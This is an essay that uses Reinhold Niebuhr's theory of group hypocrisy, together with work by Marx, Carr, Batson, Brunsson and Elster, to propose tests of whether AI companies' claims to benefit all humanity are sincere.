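# Group hypocrisy and AI companies' claim to serve all humanity

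## How Niebuhr explains a group's claim to serve everyone

Three of the leading AI companies describe their purpose in nearly the same words. OpenAI has reworded its mission several times since 2015 and now says that it exists "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Anthropic gives its purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". Google DeepMind's version is "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Each is a universal claim, a group's statement that what it does serves everyone. The companies also have owners to satisfy, rivals to beat, and much money and influence to gain if the technology succeeds. How accurately does the claim describe what they are doing, how much does it hide what they want, and could the people inside tell the difference?

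Reinhold Niebuhr (1892–1971), an American Protestant theologian, worked on this question for most of his career. He argued that dominant groups, those with enough power or privilege that others must live with their decisions, habitually present their own interest as the good of everyone, often without knowing it. This report calls this habit group hypocrisy, though the groups Niebuhr described mostly believe what they say, unlike hypocrites in the ordinary sense, who know the truth and hide it.

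A frontier AI company builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, as these three do. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while other people reserve the term for systems with the full range of human mental abilities. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one, and OpenAI's business has been one since October 2025. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary shareholder-owned company.

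### From Detroit to Christian realism

Niebuhr learned about group hypocrisy as a pastor in Detroit, where he led Bethel Evangelical Church from 1915 to 1928. In those years the car industry boomed and the city's population tripled to a million and a half. Henry Ford justified his economic policies on humanitarian grounds, saying they brought workers great profits. According to Patterson's *The Making of a Christian Realist*, Niebuhr saw that the great profits went to Ford, while the workers had become cogs in an assembly line. After one pastoral visit, he wrote in his diary about a sick man of 55 or 57 who had lost his job before he fell ill and would have a desperate time finding another. Niebuhr openly scoffed at Ford's generosity and let unions hold rallies in his church when other venues were closed to them.

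Niebuhr had arrived in Detroit with the liberal theology of his day, confident in human goodness and steady moral progress. He left convinced that self-interest mixes with even the best intentions, and that the moral homilies he and others preached had not changed collective behaviour by "a hair's breadth". Christian realism, the school of thought he went on to lead, holds that self-interest and self-deception are permanent in political life because human beings are sinful.

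Niebuhr also criticized his own profession, the ministry. In a diary entry of 1928, which Patterson reproduces, he describes ministers who proclaim great ideals without hinting at how these bear on current disputes. Such a preacher thinks he is heroic because he knows that applying the ideals would have dangerous consequences. The congregation either fails to see how they apply or is quietly grateful that he has left this out. Everyone goes home content without anyone having lied. Mission statements also tend to name an ideal and leave out the case in which acting on it would hurt.

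### Two claims on one loyalty

In *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932), Niebuhr argues that individuals and groups behave by sharply different moral standards. A person will sometimes put someone else's interest first, but a group hardly ever does. He uses the term "collective egoism" for a group's tendency to put itself first more strongly than its members would in their private lives.

In Chapter 4, Niebuhr treats the nation as the clearest case of group selfishness. Sympathy depends on contact, and citizens know foreigners only at a distance. Self-criticism is also harder for a nation than for a person, because the nation has to tolerate internal conflict and its leaders find it difficult to tell a moral critic from a traitor. The unselfishness of the members makes things worse. When a soldier gives his life for his country, the country uses his sacrifice for its own ends. Niebuhr writes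 that "patriotism transmutes individual unselfishness into national egoism". If he is right, the sincerity and sacrifice of a group's members are weak evidence that the group is unselfish, and may even help it to be selfish.

The next part of Niebuhr's explanation is hypocrisy, which Patterson quotes him as calling "perhaps the most significant moral characteristic of a nation". A nation asks its citizens for loyalty both because it is their own community, which outsiders don't belong to, and because it stands for universal values such as civilisation, freedom or justice. The first appeal works on the emotions and the second on the mind, and Niebuhr thinks that the two are incompatible. If the values really are universal, a citizen owes them loyalty even when another country serves them better, whereas loyalty to the nation as such doesn't depend on those values. A nation that wants the full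 benefit of both appeals has to pretend that they never conflict, and it can keep up the pretence only through some form of deception. This is hardest in war, when the nation is plainly one party among others but needs the most devotion, so its leaders announce that it is fighting for civilisation itself.

A critic might answer that the two grounds need not conflict, since someone can both love their own country and think that, on the whole, it does the world good. That seems right, and it is a weakness in how Niebuhr states the point. His argument does establish the narrower claim that a group with two grounds for loyalty always has a motive to deny that they conflict. We should therefore expect the group to deny a conflict whether or not one exists.

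In Niebuhr's account, members of a group deceive in different ways. The politician does it consciously, to get the devotion he needs, although he may come to believe his own deceptions. The ordinary citizen deceives himself naively and without intent; to him the nation is simply society, and its values look absolute. Educated people have learned from their religion or philosophy that a moral value must be universal to be real, so they cannot throw themselves into a national cause until they have found a universal reason for it, which they then do. Niebuhr called such people "the worst liars of war-time", and had in mind the professors on each side of the First World War who explained that their own country was defending civilisation. He also gave American examples, including President McKinley's reasons for taking the Philippines.

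Niebuhr thought that intelligence and moral seriousness create a demand for better propaganda. This is the least intuitive part of his theory, because we usually expect those qualities to protect people against propaganda, and it may be the most important part for a company full of researchers. Little (1993), in a scholarly rereading of the book, draws the practical lesson that, in foreign policy, moral language that statesmen use without self-criticism diverts attention from their real motives.

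### Four defences of privilege

In Chapter 5, Niebuhr turns from nations to classes and argues that the privileged are more hypocritical than the poor because they have more to justify. Reason tends towards equal justice, so anyone who wants to justify a special advantage has to show that it benefits the whole of society. But actual inequalities are larger than any such argument could support, so privileged people put their intelligence into "inventing specious proofs" that the general interest depends on what they happen to hold. He describes four of these proofs, which rely on one another.

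The most common argument is that privilege is fair payment for useful service. Niebuhr concedes that it has some merit. Every society pays more for some kinds of work, and he observes that even Soviet Russia had been unable to do without unequal rewards. For that reason, people can always make this argument, even when their service is slight or their reward is far out of proportion to it.

The claim that privilege is a reward for service is harder to defend when the advantage is inherited, because the reward comes before the service. The holder then has to claim superior ability as well, saying that other people could not have done the job. Niebuhr objects that privileged groups deny others the chance to develop an ability and then cite the lack of it. White Southerners opposed votes for Black citizens, arguing that many could not read, while no Southern state gave Black children schools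 equal to those of white children. He added that educated Black citizens met with more hatred than uneducated ones, which suggests that illiteracy had never been the real objection.

A group can justify its privileges by claiming superior virtue as well as superior ability. The commercial middle class liked to see its wealth as the reward of thrift, diligence and clean living. It took poverty as proof that the poor were lazy or careless with money, and so believed that property was distributed according to merit. This belief is flattering, and those who hold it can do so sincerely because many of them have worked hard.

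The last defence, that the privileged guard peace and order, is perhaps their favourite, according to Niebuhr. They equate the arrangement that benefits them with order itself. Every society fears disorder, and no society has ever made peace without building some injustice into it, so anyone who wants to remove the injustice seems to threaten the peace. Niebuhr gives the example of a strike, in which newspapers on the owners' side deplore the workers' violence while calling for the militia. They see no contradiction because the owners' own force, which consists of economic power and a police force that everyone takes to be impartial, is hard to see. Niebuhr thinks they can say this in complete good faith.

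Niebuhr also noticed that the powerful share their money more readily than their power. This generosity supports all four defences because it makes the privileged look useful and good without reducing their power.

### Why honesty is no cure

Niebuhr did not expect much from telling dominant groups to stop pretending. Most of the people he describes are already sincere, so an appeal to be sincere would change nothing for them. Education will not end the pretence either, if educated people produce the most convincing excuses. The pretence also helps a nation keep its hold on its citizens, which would weaken if the nation openly fought only for its own advantage.

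A worse possibility is that a group becomes honest by dropping its universal claim and keeping its selfishness. Niebuhr (1944) discusses this in *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness*, which takes the two names in its title from the Gospel of Luke. The children of darkness are moral cynics who recognise no law beyond their own will and interest. His main example is the Nazis, who were quite frank about it. The children of light believe that self-interest should answer to a higher law. Niebuhr thinks they are better people but usually foolish, because they underestimate the strength of self-interest "among themselves" as well as among their enemies.

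A hypocrite is better than a cynic in one respect, because he admits a standard that other people can hold him to. Niebuhr hoped for about that much from nations in 1932, when he wrote that the best one could expect was that they should "justify their hypocrisies by a slight measure of real international achievement". He thought anything more would depend on power, and that an exploited group should not wait for its masters to see themselves clearly. As Patterson summarises it, he held that tolerable justice between groups requires each to have enough power to counterbalance those that might exploit it.

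### Pride and the limited point of view

Niebuhr's *The Nature and Destiny of Man* explains why self-deception should be universal. Its two volumes, published in 1941 and 1943, grew out of lectures at Edinburgh. The Gifford Lectures archive describes the first volume as contrasting the biblical emphasis on the universality of sin with the "essentially easy conscience" of modern people.

Niebuhr starts from the claim that people are anxious because they are finite, tied to one body, place and time, yet free enough to see beyond these limits and to know that they will die. He compares their position to that of a sailor climbing a mast, with the waves below him and the crow's nest above. Anxiety is not itself a sin, and it lies behind both creative and destructive work. But people without faith in God try to get rid of it by making themselves secure, and so they fall into what Niebuhr calls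 pride, claiming more power, knowledge or goodness than a finite creature can have.

In *Man the Sinner*, Patterson describes several forms of pride. People with the pride of power seek control over others, sometimes because they feel secure and sometimes because they feel insecure. Intellectual pride is mistaking partial knowledge for final knowledge, so that a thinker sees error in everyone else but cannot imagine making the same error himself. Moral pride is treating one's own standard as the standard for everyone. Niebuhr thought it lay behind history's greatest cruelties, because most evil is done by people who wrongly believe they are good. Spiritual pride goes further by claiming God's approval for that standard.

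A group's claim to serve everyone mostly involves intellectual and moral pride. Everyone sees the world from a particular position within it, and pride consists in forgetting this. In a passage that Time magazine quoted, Niebuhr says that man pretends to "a degree of knowledge which is beyond the limit of finite life", and he calls this the "ideological taint" in all human knowledge. On Patterson's reading, the deception is partly ignorance, because the self easily takes itself for the whole world, and partly a lie that keeps the self secure.

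Niebuhr wrote that the group is "more arrogant, hypocritical, self-centered and more ruthless" than the individual, and he found two exaggerations in the pride of nations. A nation claims to be more devoted to its values than it is, and it takes those values to be more absolute than they are. A group can have either fault without the other. By inference, an AI company with the first fault would care less about benefiting humanity than it says. A company with the second might care a great deal, but its idea of what benefits humanity would reflect the views of a particular industry in a particular place.

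I think it would be hasty to say that most of Niebuhr's explanation holds up for someone who doesn't share his faith, because his theology is what makes the diagnosis apply to everybody.

Historical evidence alone can support Niebuhr's observations about nations and classes, and secular writers have made very similar ones. Psychologists have also disputed his starting point. Carl Rogers, the American psychotherapist, objected after thirty years of practice that the people he treated suffered from too little self-love. Patterson grants that Niebuhr had little to say about the failings of the weak. This omission matters less in a theory of powerful groups than it would in a theory of human nature.

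### Marx, Engels and Carr

Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels had made the charge without any theology in *The German Ideology*, a manuscript of 1845–46. Each new ruling class, they wrote, has "to represent its interest as the common interest of all the members of society", because it needs allies to defeat the class it is replacing. Critics of business tend to leave out their qualification that the claim is largely true at the start, when the rising class shares an interest with everyone else the old order held down. Marx wrote in a marginal note that "in the beginning this illusion is true". The claim becomes false later, as the new rulers acquire interests of their own but keep making it.

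The British historian E. H. Carr, who acknowledged a debt to Niebuhr, applied the idea to international politics in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939). He criticized the doctrine of the "harmony of interests", which holds that whoever pursues their own interest also serves the community's. British statesmen had preached free trade as a benefit to the world when Britain, as the leading industrial power, stood to gain most from it. Carr called the doctrine "an ingenious moral device invoked, in perfect sincerity, by privileged groups". He also saw that a group's dominance can make the doctrine partly true. If a group is so powerful that its collapse would drag down everybody else, its power has given everybody a real interest in its success.

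Niebuhr adopted several of Marx's ideas: that people's views depend on their place in society, that classes conflict, and that the ideals of the powerful deserve suspicion. He ran for Congress as a Socialist in 1930. But he disagreed with Marxists about what distorts people's views. They blamed property, so they thought a class without property could see clearly and a society without property would not need the illusion. Niebuhr blamed pride, which a change of ownership cannot remove. In the 1944 book, he complains that every modern school of thought blames some institution for human selfishness, whether bad government, a faulty economy or poor education, and that none asks how essentially good people came to build such institutions.

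He therefore applied the charge to all sides. He says the middle classes who overthrew feudalism had a "generous idealism" mixed with self-interest, and "mistook" their "own progress for the progress of the world". The priests and aristocrats they overthrew had defended privileges in the name of a universal order. He found the same fault in revolutionaries who spoke for the workers. His reasoning also applies to people who accuse AI companies of hypocrisy. A rival firm, a politician, an academic or a campaigning group may benefit from the accusation and may also believe it sincerely.

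Niebuhr separated sin from guilt to explain how a charge that applies to everyone can still help us judge particular people. He argued that all people are equally sinners but not equally guilty, because those with more power do more harm with the same pride. This is a reason to be especially suspicious of the powerful, but it doesn't show which of their claims are false.

### The defences in the language of AI companies

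Each of Niebuhr's four defences resembles things AI companies say. This comparison is an inference, since he wrote about landowners, manufacturers and empires. A statement that resembles one of his defences can still be true.

The appeal to payment for useful service corresponds to AI companies' argument that profits and large investments make their mission possible. They argue that research and computing are expensive, customers pay because the products help them, and the revenue funds work on safety. Much of this is plainly correct. Niebuhr would object to the amount, because showing that some return is necessary does not show that a particular fortune or degree of control is necessary.

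Companies claim superior ability when they say that the technology is too technical or fast-moving for outsiders to govern, or that only people with access to the most advanced models can study their dangers. This argument is similar in structure to the one about the Southern schools, though the case is less grave. Outsiders may indeed know less, but it matters how much of their ignorance comes from the companies' own decisions about who may examine the models.

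AI companies' counterpart to the claim of superior virtue is the argument that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, so it had better be someone careful. Anthropic has made this argument most fully. It is more modest than the manufacturers' praise of their own thrift, since the company only needs to be better than its rivals. But a company can easily convince itself that it meets this standard, and every competitor can make the same argument about the others.

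The claim to guard peace and order corresponds to the argument that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI, so rules that slow the leading American companies would endanger everyone. As in the strike, the person who asks for a change is held responsible for the disorder that might follow. The danger may still be real. Niebuhr argued for fighting Hitler when many of his fellow clergy were pacifists, and he would have agreed that some enemies are worse than oneself.

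The double claim on loyalty also applies to AI companies. An employee who owns shares has a financial reason to want the company to win, and the mission gives another. As long as both reasons favor the same actions, nobody needs to ask which one motivates the employee.

Unlike anyone on Niebuhr's list, the AI companies warn that their own work is dangerous. His privileged classes said that their position was safe for society and that their critics were the danger. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies kept building the technology, partly on the ground that something so dangerous should be built by responsible developers.

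## How a charge of hypocrisy can be tested

There are several possible explanations when an AI company warns about extinction but keeps building the technology. Its leaders might not believe the warning. They might believe it but have persuaded themselves that their own work is an exception. They might intend to be careful and keep falling short. Or they might be right that careful developers make everyone safer, and also be profiting from the work. Critics call all of these hypocrisy, and they often treat evidence for one as proof of another.

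### Four meanings of the charge

Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen point out in *Timely Hypocrisy?* (2020), an article on how companies talk about social responsibility, that a hypocrite used to be someone who did what he condemned in others. Today people use "hypocrisy" for almost any gap between an organisation's words and its conduct, whether or not the organisation has condemned anybody.

A group lies when its leaders know that the claim is false. It deceives itself when its members believe the claim because it suits them, and would otherwise have noticed the problem with it. Niebuhr mostly had self-deception in mind. A sincere group may also fail to live up to its aim, like a smoker who wants to quit but keeps smoking. Sometimes the claim is true and making it also benefits the group, so the accusation is mistaken. We should expect the group to behave differently in each case.

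| What the charge means | What insiders say in private | What the group does when the mission is costly | What it does when awkward facts come out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lie | Something different from the public claim | Follows its interest wherever it expects to get away with it | Hides or denies them |
| Self-deception | Much the same as in public | Follows its interest and finds that the mission required this | Explains them away or avoids looking |
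| Failure to live up to a sincere aim | Admissions and quarrels about the shortfall | Sometimes pays the cost and sometimes gives way | Admits them and changes course, often late |
| A true claim that also pays | Much the same, with frank talk about profit | Depends on which motive is stronger | Offers evidence that outsiders can check |

Self-deception and a true claim that is also profitable are the hardest to tell apart. In both cases insiders say in private what they say in public, and they behave identically as long as the same actions serve both the mission and profit. An observer can distinguish them only when the mission and profit require different actions, or when an outsider measures whether the promised benefit has arrived. A lie is easier to identify, provided someone obtains the private papers. Real organisations are also mixtures, in which a chief executive may be lying about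 something the staff sincerely believe.

### Why a self-serving claim may still be true

Suppose a drug company says its vaccine prevents measles. The company makes money from the vaccine and might well say the same thing if the vaccine didn't work, but that doesn't affect whether vaccinated children catch measles. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a belief is false because of where it came from or why somebody holds it.

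It may be very convenient for an AI company to believe that its success is good for humanity. That helps explain why people there believe it, but we would still have to find out whether it is true. Anyone who has just read Niebuhr on the four defences of privilege may overlook this. Marx and Carr, both strong critics of ruling groups, thought that such claims could be true for a time or in part.

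Motive matters when we cannot check a claim ourselves, because we then have to rely on the speaker's word, which is less reliable if the speaker gains from our agreement. A company's assurance that its product is safe is weak evidence, but a safety test that outsiders can repeat is equally good evidence whoever produced it. Motive also helps us predict what a company will do. If it benefits the public because doing so is profitable, we should expect the benefit to shrink when the profit ends. AI companies' claims to serve all humanity are largely promises about a technology they have not finished building, so their motives matter more than the vaccine maker's.

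### If every powerful group is hypocritical

Niebuhr's theory is hard to use as an accusation, because if every dominant group presents its own interest as the general good, no conduct could count against the charge. A critic can say that a company acts from self-interest when it takes a profitable contract, and that it is trying to improve its reputation or indulging in moral pride when it turns the contract down. A critic who can explain either decision afterwards has not predicted which one the company would make, and has no more reason to accuse this company than any other.

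Niebuhr has no good answer to this when he charges every group with hypocrisy, because the charge then rests on a doctrine of sin that no company's conduct could confirm or refute. But he also made more limited claims, which we can test.

Reinhold Niebuhr's account implies that hypocrisy comes in degrees. He hoped that nations would justify their pretensions by some real achievement, which makes sense only if some nations achieve more than others. His distinction between equal sin and unequal guilt also implies this. Self-interest will always be present, so an investigator can look instead at how far a group's conduct departs from its claim and how much harm follows.

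Two groups with the same illusion could also respond very differently when somebody points it out. In a passage from *The Irony of American History* (1952) that Crisis Magazine quotes, Niebuhr describes situations in which a hidden defect turns a virtue into a vice, or vanity turns strength into weakness. People who become aware of this can recognise their pretensions and feel contrition, but if they see no possibility of forgiveness, they may respond with a "desperate accentuation" of the same vanities. Niebuhr meant religious forgiveness, but something similar can happen in companies. An executive who expects any admission to be used in a lawsuit has a reason not to make one, even if he is privately sorry.

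Niebuhr also allowed that a group's honest illusion can become dishonest if the group keeps holding it against the facts. In 1800 a British mill owner could believe that the factories were enriching everybody and perhaps know no better. By the 1840s Parliament had published volumes of testimony about children working in mills and mines, and an owner who still believed it had to make an effort to avoid that evidence. We can therefore replace an unanswerable question about sincerity with a historical one about what the group's members knew and when. Facts emerge gradually and are often ambiguous, so we can't date the change exactly, but we can say that a belief was easier to hold honestly in one decade than in the next.

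### Morel and the Congo

Niebuhr writes in *Moral Man and Immoral Society* that Britain backed a campaign against abuses in the Congo only while it was useful. At the end of the nineteenth century King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo as a private possession, and his agents forced its people to gather rubber by taking hostages, flogging and killing. E. D. Morel, a clerk with a Liverpool shipping line, noticed that the ships came back full of rubber and ivory but went out carrying little except guns and ammunition, and he concluded that nobody was paying for the rubber. Morel left his job and spent the next decade exposing the system, and the British government took up his cause. By Niebuhr's account, the government lost interest once it wanted Belgium's friendship, as a war against Germany became more likely.

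Morel's claims were true throughout, whatever the Foreign Office hoped to gain from them. Britain's early support reveals little about its motives, because British merchants resented Leopold's monopoly, so Britain had both moral and commercial reasons for the same policy. Its later conduct is more informative, because by then those reasons favored different policies.

Niebuhr's example is a good one, but it is less clear-cut than he makes it, because there is a rival explanation. Belgium took the colony away from the king in 1908 and began to reform it. Britain refused to recognise the transfer until 1913, the year Morel's own association declared its work done and dissolved itself. A defender of the government could say that it dropped the cause because the cause had largely succeeded. To choose between the two accounts, a historian would want to know what ministers were writing to one another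 at the time.

### Five tests

We can derive a conflict test from the Morel case, which is to examine what a group does when its mission and its interest call for different actions, and how much it loses by its choice. The size of the loss matters because a rich company can easily give up a small contract, whereas a large and lasting loss is hard to explain by self-interest. But it is difficult to establish that there was a conflict at all. A company that turns business away may expect better recruits, friendlier regulators or more loyal customers in return, in which case the choice also serves its interest. We also cannot apply the test to the long periods when mission and interest agree.

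The private-record test compares what a group says in public with what its members said or wrote when they expected privacy. It is the best way to catch a lie, but a clean result doesn't clear the group, because members who have deceived themselves will say the same things in private. The available records are also a biased sample. Most come out through leaks and lawsuits, and a lawyer with a million emails to choose from will show the court the few most damaging. A single executive's email may reflect a passing mood or the losing side of an internal argument. People who have seen others' emails used this way also learn to write every message as if a judge would read it.

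The revision test examines whether a group keeps a promise that has become hard to keep, withdraws it openly with reasons, or quietly reinterprets it. Keeping the promise at a real sacrifice is evidence of sincerity. An open withdrawal is harder to interpret, because circumstances change and a sincere group may have promised something foolish, but outsiders can at least judge the reasons. We would expect quiet reinterpretation from people who want both the credit for the promise and the freedom to break it. The test works only on promises precise enough to break, so an assessment should also note how precise a company's promises are.

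The same-standard test, which is the closest to the old meaning of hypocrisy, is whether a group judges itself by the rule it applies to its rivals. A company might call a competitor's secrecy dangerous while keeping the same things secret, or describe a competitor's lobbying as corruption and its own as education. The accused will usually reply that the two cases differ, and sometimes they do. It helps to check whether the group mentioned the supposed difference before needing it as a defense. Consistency proves rather little, since a group can apply a bad rule to everyone, including itself.

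The last test, control, is whether a group lets someone it does not control judge or stop it. It follows from Niebuhr's observation that the powerful give up money more readily than power. It is also the only one of the five tests that offers a remedy for self-deception, because a group that cannot see its own bias can still submit to someone who doesn't share it. But a sincere group may refuse control because it thinks the available controllers are incompetent or hostile, and it may be right. A selfish group may welcome a weak overseer to avoid a strong one. So we need to know who appoints and pays the overseer, what the overseer can see, and whether the overseer has ever stopped the group from doing something it wanted to do.

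### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Most results of these tests will be suggestive without being decisive, and it is easy to give them too much weight or too little. It helps to compare how likely the evidence would be under each explanation. Statisticians call the result of dividing one probability by the other a likelihood ratio, and the rule for using it is short:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

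Suppose that, before looking at a hypothetical company's conduct, we put the odds that it places its mission above its own interest at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The company then refuses a profitable contract on principle. Suppose also that a company that puts its mission first would refuse such a contract 60% of the time, and one that puts its interest first would refuse it 10% of the time. The refusal is six times as likely from a company that puts its mission first, so the odds rise to 6 to 4, a probability of 60%.

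Suppose that the refusal also helps the company's brand. A selfish company would then have its own reason to refuse, so we raise its chance of refusing from 10% to 30%. The likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 2, and the odds become only 2 to 4, a probability of 33%. The company may still have refused for the best of reasons, but its refusal is much weaker evidence of them.

If the company had accepted the contract when refusing would not have helped its brand, the odds that it was mission-governed would have dropped to 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. This is because a mission-governed company would accept 40% of the time and an interest-governed one 90% of the time. The refusal is informative because the company could have accepted and lowered these odds. A critic who thinks that a clever selfish company would always behave just as a sincere one does is using a likelihood ratio of 1, so nothing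 the company does can count for or against his charge.

The figures are made up, and reasonable people would disagree about them and about the starting odds. A strict follower of Niebuhr might begin at 1 to 50, and even the stronger refusal would take him only to 6 to 50, or about 11%. We also can't multiply the results of all five tests together, because a company that refuses a contract for the publicity may well publish its reasons and invite in a friendly auditor for the publicity too, in which case all three acts reflect the same motive. The choice between mission and interest is also cruder than Niebuhr's own picture, in which the two mix in the same person. Still, to do the arithmetic, a critic has to say what he would have expected from a company that meant its claim.

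### Batson's coin

Psychologists can create conflicts between interest and principle, rather than wait for them to occur as historians must. C. Daniel Batson of the University of Kansas and his colleagues created such conflicts in a series of experiments that began with *In a Very Different Voice* (1997). They asked each participant to assign two tasks, one to themselves and one to another person. One task offered a chance of a reward, and the other was dull. The experimenters did not mention morality in the first study, and 16 of 20 participants gave themselves the task with the possible reward. Only one person said afterwards that this had been the moral thing to do.

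In the second study, the experimenters suggested flipping a coin as a fair method, and ten of the 20 participants flipped it. If they had all abided by the result, about five would have got the good task, but nine did. With a fair coin, at least nine out of ten would win only about 1% of the time. In a third study, participants could let the experimenter assign the tasks, and they were significantly more likely to accept the assignment when it gave them the good one. Batson's group concluded that many people want to appear moral while avoiding, if possible, the sacrifices that being moral requires, a motive they called moral hypocrisy.

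Each of these studies is weak evidence on its own because the groups had only 20 people, but the pattern recurred. Across the series, 85 to 90% of those who flipped the coin gave themselves the better task. They also rated their decision as more moral than did people who took the better task without flipping a coin, even though the coin had not decided who got which task.

Some of these people might have won the toss honestly and felt good about it, which would explain the higher ratings without any hypocrisy. *Moral hypocrisy* (Batson, Thompson and Chen, 2002) tested this explanation and found no support for it, or for the idea that people cheated on the coin toss because social standards were not on their minds. A later review, *Moral masquerades* (Batson, 2008), reported little evidence in these experiments that people wanted to be moral for its own sake. Even asking participants to imagine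 themselves in the other person's place had a limited effect.

Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, considered two ways hypocrites might fool themselves and not only others. A person can misperceive what he did as moral, or he can avoid comparing what he did with his standards. Their evidence pointed to avoidance. This fits Niebuhr's diary rather well, since the preacher in it did much the same by never mentioning how his ideals applied.

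A later paper, also called *Moral hypocrisy*, reported three experiments with 256 participants and came to a less charitable conclusion. The researchers used a dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money and the other has no say. Players were willing to let a supposedly fair coin decide only if they could fudge the result. Someone who accepts a coin flip only when he can fudge it seems to know in advance that he will cheat. The hypocrites also tended to value conformity, which suggests that they cared how they looked to others. If this is right, individual hypocrisy involves more lying and less innocent illusion than Niebuhr believed. The two findings can both be true, because a person can half-know something and take care not to think about it. But they make it risky to assume that people whose principles always favour them are sincere.

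Both sets of results suggest caution about the control test, because someone who expects to be able to bend a fair procedure gives up little by agreeing to it.

These results may not apply directly to companies. The participants made one small decision and had little to lose. The experimenters supplied the principle, so participants who went along with the suggestion about a coin may never have regarded it as their own rule, whereas a company writes its own mission statement and repeats it for years. Reporters, regulators and former employees also watch companies, which could make companies more honest than an anonymous volunteer or only better at appearing honest.

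### Hypocrisy without hypocrites

A company also differs from a lab volunteer, who both flips the coin and takes the good task, because one department can write the company's principles while another signs its contracts. Nils Brunsson, a Swedish organisation theorist, argued in *Organizing for Inconsistencies* (1986) that an organisation can contradict itself even though none of its members does. He had studied local governments in Sweden and noticed that they depended on groups with incompatible demands. Such an organisation can satisfy one group by what it says, another by what it decides and a third by what it produces. He later called this "organized hypocrisy".

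His best example is a city whose voters wanted a lot of construction, although there was money for only one large project. Before an election, the leading politicians drew up a list of 44 investments with a school at the top and campaigned on building it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, the same politicians ranked the school next to last on a new list. The budget a month later left it out. The following year, the city carried out just one of the projects in that budget, a new town hall.

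Brunsson's explanation doesn't depend on the politicians in this story being hypocrites in the ordinary sense, though they may well have been. Different parties speak for different voters, a budget is a compromise between them, and the officials who carry it out have their own priorities, so the city can promise a school and build itself a town hall even if everyone involved is consistent. People who have to play two roles may adapt to each. In one town that Brunsson followed for eight years, some politicians agreed to decisions in the executive, where they felt their job was to get things done, and voted against the same decisions in the council, where they felt it was to display disagreement.

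If a safety researcher writes privately that caution comes first and a sales manager writes privately that growth does, neither is lying, but the company as a whole may still be saying one thing and doing another. This complicates all the tests, so it is more useful to ask which people believe in the company's mission, and whether they can stop the others, than to ask whether "the company" believes in it. Niebuhr thought the sincerity of members was weak evidence that a group was unselfish, and Brunsson explains why without relying on theology.

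### Whether hypocrisy can do good

Some writers think critics are too hard on hypocrisy. La Rochefoucauld, the seventeenth-century French moralist, called it the tribute that vice pays to virtue, and several modern scholars have argued that this tribute has value.

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, based his version on the contrast between the secret ballot, in which people can vote in their own interest without telling anyone, and public debate (*The Market and the Forum*, 1986). A selfish speaker can't win a debate by saying that a policy would be good for him, so he has to find a reason that other people could accept. After arguing for the common good for long enough, he may come to care about it, although Elster doubted that this would happen reliably. Elster later called this effect the "civilizing force of hypocrisy".

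In a 1995 essay that draws on the records of the American constitutional convention, Elster examines how self-interested people use impartial arguments as a tactic, for example when a negotiator presents a threat as a warning. Such people face two constraints. If a principle fits the speaker's interest too perfectly, the audience sees through it, so he has to choose one that partly goes against his interest. And once he has used a principle in public, he can't easily drop it when it favours his opponent. A company that demands strict safety rules for its rivals may therefore have to follow them itself, even if its motives haven't changed.

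The constraint on choosing too convenient a principle weakens the conflict test. If Elster is right, a shrewd hypocrite will make a modest sacrifice to be believed, so we should expect modest sacrifices from sincere and insincere companies alike. Only a sacrifice larger than credibility requires would be strong evidence of sincerity.

Elster's argument also depends on there being few respectable principles to choose from, but in many disputes there are plenty. A group that wants higher pay can appeal to effort, skill, danger, seniority, need, what it earned last year or what its neighbours earn now, and will probably find one that suits it. The argument is strongest where a company has already committed itself to a specific principle and an audience remembers it.

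Christensen and colleagues make a similar case for companies. Their 2013 paper on corporate social responsibility (CSR), *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, argued that a gap between what a company says about its responsibilities and what it does is not necessarily bad, and can lead to improvement. They say that talk is itself a kind of action. A company that describes itself as better than it is gives employees and critics something to hold it to, and may discover what it would take to deserve the description. In the 2020 article they cite research on the oil company Shell, whose high-minded talk about sustainable development drew it into discussions with its critics and eventually led it to change some of its practices. If we insisted that companies claim only what they have already achieved, they might describe themselves more accurately but aim lower.

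Brunsson replies that talk can take the place of action. In a later book, which Christensen and colleagues quote, he wrote that "talk and decisions in one direction compensate for actions in the opposite direction". On this view, setting up a council for gender equality makes it easier to do nothing, because everybody is reassured that somebody is dealing with the problem. The promised school likewise satisfied the parents long enough for the politicians to win the election. If Brunsson is right, a noble mission statement could be evidence that the company tends to act contrary to it.

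Neither side has shown that its pattern is the usual one. Christensen and colleagues concede that Brunsson's pattern is a real risk. Their example is several large chocolate makers that have declared their support for ending child slavery, while child labour in West Africa still supplies them with cheap cocoa. Their defence of aspiration is also conditional, since they say it works when people inside and outside the company take the goals seriously and demand action. This is a considerable concession, because it means that the good comes from the pressure at least as much as from the talk. It is largely consistent with Niebuhr's view that justice comes from countervailing power, not fine sentiments.

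Another weakness of the defence is that almost any broken promise can pass for an aspiration not yet met, and a company can claim to be working towards a goal for decades. We need some way to tell companies that are improving slowly from those that will never get there. Christensen and colleagues help by describing four ways in which companies handle the gap between what they say and what they do over time. In aspiration, a company states a goal that it doesn't yet meet. In deferment, it keeps the goal but postpones the action. In evasion, it plays down an awkward past or changes the subject. In re-narration, it edits that past into a more flattering story.

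The paper's example of deferment is Nike, which ran a campaign for equality while critics accused it of paying its own workers unequally. Its chief executive promised a review of pay, and the company gave millions of dollars to equality projects in local communities. The paper calls this "displaced action" because it did not address the complaint. Nike might have needed time to address the complaint, but nobody could tell from the grants whether it did.

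The revision test therefore depends on which of these changes a company makes and in what order. If a sincere group set a dated goal and found the work harder than it thought, we would expect it to explain the delay publicly and set a new date. A group that has replaced action with talk can look the same in the first year, but we would expect it to drop the date, then the number, and finally to claim that the goal never meant what everyone took it to mean.

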